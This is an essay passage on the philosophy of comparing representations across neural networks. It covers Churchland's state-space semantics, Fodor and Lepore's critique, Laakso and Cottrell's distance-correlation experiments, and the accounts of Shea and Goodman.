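The result for GPT-2 and Pythia agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but models in one family also share training data and many design choices, which could make their representations similar even if their mechanisms differed. A stricter test would compare two models from the same family that have been shown to solve the task differently.

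## What do philosophers say about when two systems represent the same thing?

Someone who reports a feature for dogs in two networks usually means that the feature stands for dogs in both, not just that its values or effects match. Philosophers call what a state stands for its content, and they argued about how to compare contents between networks long before CKA existed. The main dispute began in 1992, when Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore criticized a theory of Paul Churchland's, and continued through several rounds of replies until 1999.

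### Content as a position in activation space

A layer's activations for one input are the coordinates of a point, and training moves the points for different inputs closer together or further apart. Churchland proposed that two states are similar in content to the extent that their points are close. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate his 1989 version with a space divided into regions. Each region is a concept, and its centre is the prototype, the most typical case. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026) describes the version in his 2012 book *Plato's Camera*. In that version, the layer holds a many-dimensional map of how things resemble and differ from one another, and concepts are the dense regions of the map.

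In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) mention two facts that the theory explains. Different people largely agree about which things are similar, and we recognize a word faster just after a related one. Both make sense if related concepts lie close together in everyone's space.

But closeness depends on the dimensions of the space. One of Churchland's examples is a simplified three-dimensional space of faces, in which faces that look alike lie near each other. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that if one dimension is nose width and we replace it with the weight of the face's owner, the distances no longer predict which faces look alike. Someone therefore has to choose the right dimensions first, and the theory gives no rule for choosing them. We could place apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, or place red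 in a space of fruits, since a typical red is the red of apples.

The 1992 objection applies this to two minds. If concepts are similar when they occupy similar positions in the same space, we need to know when your space is the same as mine. At the least, the dimensions of the two spaces must mean the same. But the theory was supposed to explain whether two things mean the same.

Fodor and Lepore also ask where a dimension gets its meaning. It can't come from a position in some further space, because the dimensions of that space would need meanings too. It could come from causes in the world, so that a dimension means redness because red things produce high values on it. But then, they argue, the concept of a dog could get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and its position in the space wouldn't be needed to explain that meaning.

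### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell accepted that meaning depends on relations within a space but denied that comparing two spaces requires matching their dimensions. They proposed measuring the distances between each network's representations of the inputs, then correlating the two sets of distances. This is representational similarity analysis with straight-line distances. It works even when the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and it doesn't require interpreting any dimension. In their comparison of monkey and human brain responses, Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini cite Laakso and Cottrell's work among earlier studies.

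Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks four different input codes, which they likened to the sense organs of different species.

| Input code | What the network receives for each sample | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Light intensity at 12 wavelengths | 12 |
| Binary | The same 12 intensities as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
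| Gaussian | The same 12 intensities, each as a bump of activity across five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's number in the collection | 3 |

They trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units. The hidden layers of networks trained on the same code had correlations above 0.87. For networks trained on different codes, the correlations were above 0.8 among the first three codes and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential code.

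The high scores among the first three codes are less impressive than they look, because the inputs were already similar. The distances between samples correlated at nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian codes, and at about 0.6 between the binary code and each of those two, which surprised Laakso and Cottrell. Only the sequential code was almost uncorrelated with the others.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only a longer version of the real code and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The rest agreed closely with other networks on the same code, with an average correlation of 0.93. Their hidden layers correlated with their own inputs at only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the agreement came mostly from what the networks had learned.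 But the correlation between networks on different codes was only about 0.3, and Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. This comparison, between the two least similar "species", gave the weakest support for their reply.

They published a longer version in 2000. According to Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), they ranked the pairs of samples by distance in each network and compared the rankings. All the networks with at least three hidden units arranged the samples similarly. Churchland had already adopted the method in 1998 as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

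### Do equal distances fix meaning?

The sequential code is a good test of what the distances can establish. Laakso and Cottrell's collection was sorted by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, so a sample's number was a fairly good guide to its colour. A network that received only these numbers had no information about light. Suppose the distances in its hidden layer exactly matched those in a network that received light intensities. It would be odd to conclude that both networks represent red, since the first is closer to representing a sample's position in the collection.

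Matching distances are also easy to get in a classifier. If two networks gather each colour into a tight cluster and space the clusters alike, their distances agree almost perfectly, whatever each network used to tell the colours apart. Even without clusters, two properties that vary together can produce the same distances. If birds with similar outlines also have similar colours, a network that measures outlines and one that measures colours will arrange the birds alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have wrongly inferred shared mechanisms from similarity analysis, and that this could explain contradictory findings about whether deep networks resemble primate visual systems.

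On Churchland's 1998 theory, as Shea quotes it, a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the world. The catalogue network might fail the second condition. Some such condition seems necessary, because distances alone do very little to determine what the points represent. A network that places five birds in a row by size has the same distances as one that places five songs in a row by length, if the spacing is the same. Structural-resemblance theories hold that relations between representations correspond to relations between the things represented, so this is a problem for them unless something else determines which things those are. Townsend (2023) extends Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate such theories on networks.

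Laakso and Cottrell's measure also relies on causes, since we have to know which sample produced each point before we can compare the distances. Fodor and Lepore could therefore ask again what the distances add. The causes seem to identify which sample a point belongs to, while the distances show which differences between samples are large for the network, so a theory of content might need both.

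Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Churchland had confused neural spaces, where each dimension is the activity of one neuron, with semantic spaces, where each dimension is a property that a person takes things to have. They argued that Laakso and Cottrell had at best explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which is much like explaining how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers. To reach a conclusion about content, Churchland needed an argument that states with the same distances to other states also have the same meaning, and Fodor and Lepore found none.

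They support this with two examples, one stronger than the other. In the first, my concept of a rock is a position on scales for hardness, colour and weight. Yours has the same position on all three, but you also have a scale for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. We evidently don't have similar concepts of rocks, even though my space fits inside yours. This example counts against Churchland's remark about comparing shapes inside a shared subspace, but not against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses the distances in each whole space. Your extra scale would change the distance between rocks and turtles, so the correlation between our two sets of distances would fall.

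The second example is harder to answer. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small group of neurons makes an animal flee. We then build the same group, with all its internal connections, into a larger brain. The group can still produce the pattern, at the same distances from its other patterns, but the pattern may no longer make the animal flee. Its effect depends on the other neurons the group is connected to. The same is true of networks B and C, which have identical hidden layers but different outputs. A defender of distances could include the downstream neurons in the comparison, but would then be comparing what the patterns do.

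### Meaning as a role

On conceptual-role theories, the content of a state depends on what causes it and what it causes. My thought that the bird in front of me is a heron has its content partly because long legs and a grey back tend to cause it, and partly because it leads me to expect the bird to eat fish. A pattern that causes flight in one brain and nothing in another has a different role in each, so these theories give the right answer about the transplanted neurons. For networks, they imply that two features represent the same thing only if they have the same causal role.

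The usual objection to defining a concept by its connections to other concepts is that no two people would share any content. Fodor and Lepore imagine that you believe Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. You can draw a conclusion from your concept of Nebraska that I can't draw from mine. If every such connection counts, our concepts of Nebraska differ, and since no two people have all the same beliefs, all our other concepts differ too. This is holism, the view that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. Fodor and Lepore think it would make communication, language learning and psychological explanation impossible. Churchland's theory has the same problem, because one person's concepts can have dimensions that another's lack.

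We could try to count only the connections that belong to a concept's meaning. For example, we might count being unmarried as part of what "bachelor" means, but not count distance from Guadalajara as part of what "Nebraska" means. This requires a general distinction between truths of meaning and ordinary facts, which W. V. Quine attacked in 1951. Fodor and Lepore don't believe in the distinction either, and they suspect that the problem has no solution without it.

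Fodor is an atomist, meaning he thinks a creature could have only one concept. He uses "anatomism" for the view between atomism and holism, that having one concept requires having some others but not all, and he thinks it inevitably collapses into holism. *Reference and Naturalism* objects that he and Lepore rely on his atomism at a crucial point in their case against holism, though they deny it. If that is right, their case should not persuade anyone who holds the intermediate view.

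Another option is to require only that contents be similar, not identical. Fodor and Lepore reply that similarity cannot replace identity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Zircons are made to look like diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond will not be content with a zircon, so we can't explain what people do by attributing desires that are merely similar to the ones they have. Similarity is also not transitive. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions. Likewise, if features in one network match those in a second well, and those in the second match those in a third well, this does not guarantee a good match between the first and third.

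Shea answers part of this. Fodor and Lepore also argued that similarity of content makes no sense without identity of content. Shea agrees, but replies that a theory based on distances does define identity, as a perfect score. Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would achieve it. Such pairs hardly ever occur in practice, so we also need degrees of similarity. This shows that the theory is coherent, but it doesn't solve the problem of the zircon, which is very similar to a diamond but differs in the one way that matters to the buyer.

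We can also describe a feature's role in a network more coarsely, as causal abstraction does. This avoids the conclusion that no two networks share anything, but we then have to decide how coarse the description should be.

### Structure that later processes use

Nicholas Shea's view lies between a theory of distances and a theory of roles. In his 2003 thesis, he argues that Churchland's critics and earlier defenders were wrong to assume that each hidden unit stands for some small property of the input. On that assumption, a network with an extra unit would have an extra dimension of meaning. Shea instead assigns content to clusters of points. Networks with different numbers of units can have the same clusters, so Fodor and Lepore's objection about dimensions no longer applies.

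A cluster represents a property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, and that matters, causally or by definition, to what the network's output represents. One of his examples is NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. Its hidden layer grouped vowels together and consonants together, and whether a letter stands for a vowel matters to its pronunciation.

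A cluster's position helps to identify it but is not part of its content. So two networks can both represent vowels even if the vowel cluster lies in a different place relative to the other clusters in each. Shea concludes that a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is good evidence that two networks share the same content if they also give the same outputs for the same samples, but that a low score does not rule out the same content. The score of 0.3 between the networks that received light intensities and those that received catalogue numbers is therefore compatible with some shared contents.

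He also suggests weighting distances by the difference they make to the next layer's response, a method he calls processing topography analysis. In his 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he argues more generally that a structure among internal states represents a structure in the world only if later processes are sensitive to it and use it to perform the system's task. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to become active together. On Shea's account, this pattern represents the layout of the places because the rat's brain uses it to choose routes.

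Network B contains a pattern that doesn't affect its output. Its hidden units are x₁ and 10x₂, and its output is x₁. In the hidden layer, the four inputs form two pairs. Points in the same pair are 2 apart, and points in different pairs are at least 20 apart. An ordinary cluster analysis would find these two groups, which differ in x₂. But x₂ doesn't affect the output, so on Shea's theory the groups have no content. If we measure distances by their effect on the output, inputs that differ only in x₂ coincide, and the two groups that remain differ in x₁. The table gives Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, computed with each kind of distance, for B and the two networks we compared it with earlier.

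| Networks compared | Distances between hidden activations | Distances by effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (same outputs) | −0.50 | 1 |
| B and C (same hidden activations) | 1 | −0.50 |

The choice of distance reverses both results and also determines what B represents. On Shea's view, the unit 10x₂ represents x₂ in network C, which outputs it, but not in network B, even though a probe could read x₂ perfectly from the unit there.

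A book has content even if nobody ever reads it, because its language is used elsewhere. No other part of network B uses the code of 10x₂, so the example of the book doesn't show that 10x₂ has content there. A unit counts as unread only if no later process would respond to it, as in B, where its output weight is zero. A smoke alarm that has never gone off doesn't meet this condition, because it would sound if there were smoke, and so it still has a use.

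Less clear cases need a threshold for how large a difference in response must be to count. Shea proposes adjusting the threshold until the space divides into a reasonable number of regions, but he leaves open whether this would work in practice. In a deep network, a difference can affect the next layer but disappear before the output, so the regions may depend on how far downstream we measure the response.

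### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman raised a more general difficulty in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). He argued that we say nothing by calling two things similar unless we specify in what respect. One of his examples was luggage at an airport, where which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may compare the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where they are going and who owns them.

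Counting shared properties cannot measure similarity if we treat every group of things as a property that its members share. Suppose a world contains only a heron, a gull and a truck. The heron and the gull share two properties, since both belong to the group of those two and to the group of all three. The heron and the truck also share two. In a world of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² such properties, so every pair is equally similar. We can avoid this by giving some properties more weight, but Goodman replied that their importance changes with our interests. Allowing unlimited readers causes a similar problem in comparisons of networks.

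Fodor and Lepore use the same principle against Churchland. Unlike identity, similarity is always similarity in some respect, and it can matter which. Replacing nose width with the person's weight as a dimension changed the respect in which nearby faces in the space were similar.

The natural reply is that our purposes determine which respect matters, as they do for the pilot and the passengers. What we are trying to explain can also determine it. Shea attributes content to clusters to explain how a network can handle new inputs. The network gives the right answer for a new sample if the sample falls into a cluster that formed during training and the later layers treat it like the other members. The relevant differences for this explanation are those that later layers respond to. But someone who wants to know whether a network and a brain region arrange the same photographs alike may have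 good reason to compare all the activity, including activity that nothing downstream uses.

Goodman could accept all this and still call the word "similar" superfluous, since we could simply say that two layers separate the same species. That is less convincing when the respect in which we compare them comes in degrees, because a correlation of 0.93 between two sets of distances gives more information than the statement that the layers have something in common. But he would be right that the correlation does not show whether distances were the right thing to compare. In Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment, some networks received light intensities and others received catalogue numbers, but all learned the same five colour names. The two groups are therefore much alike in which names they will give to the samples, but not in which samples they treat as nearly the same, where the correlation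 is 0.3.
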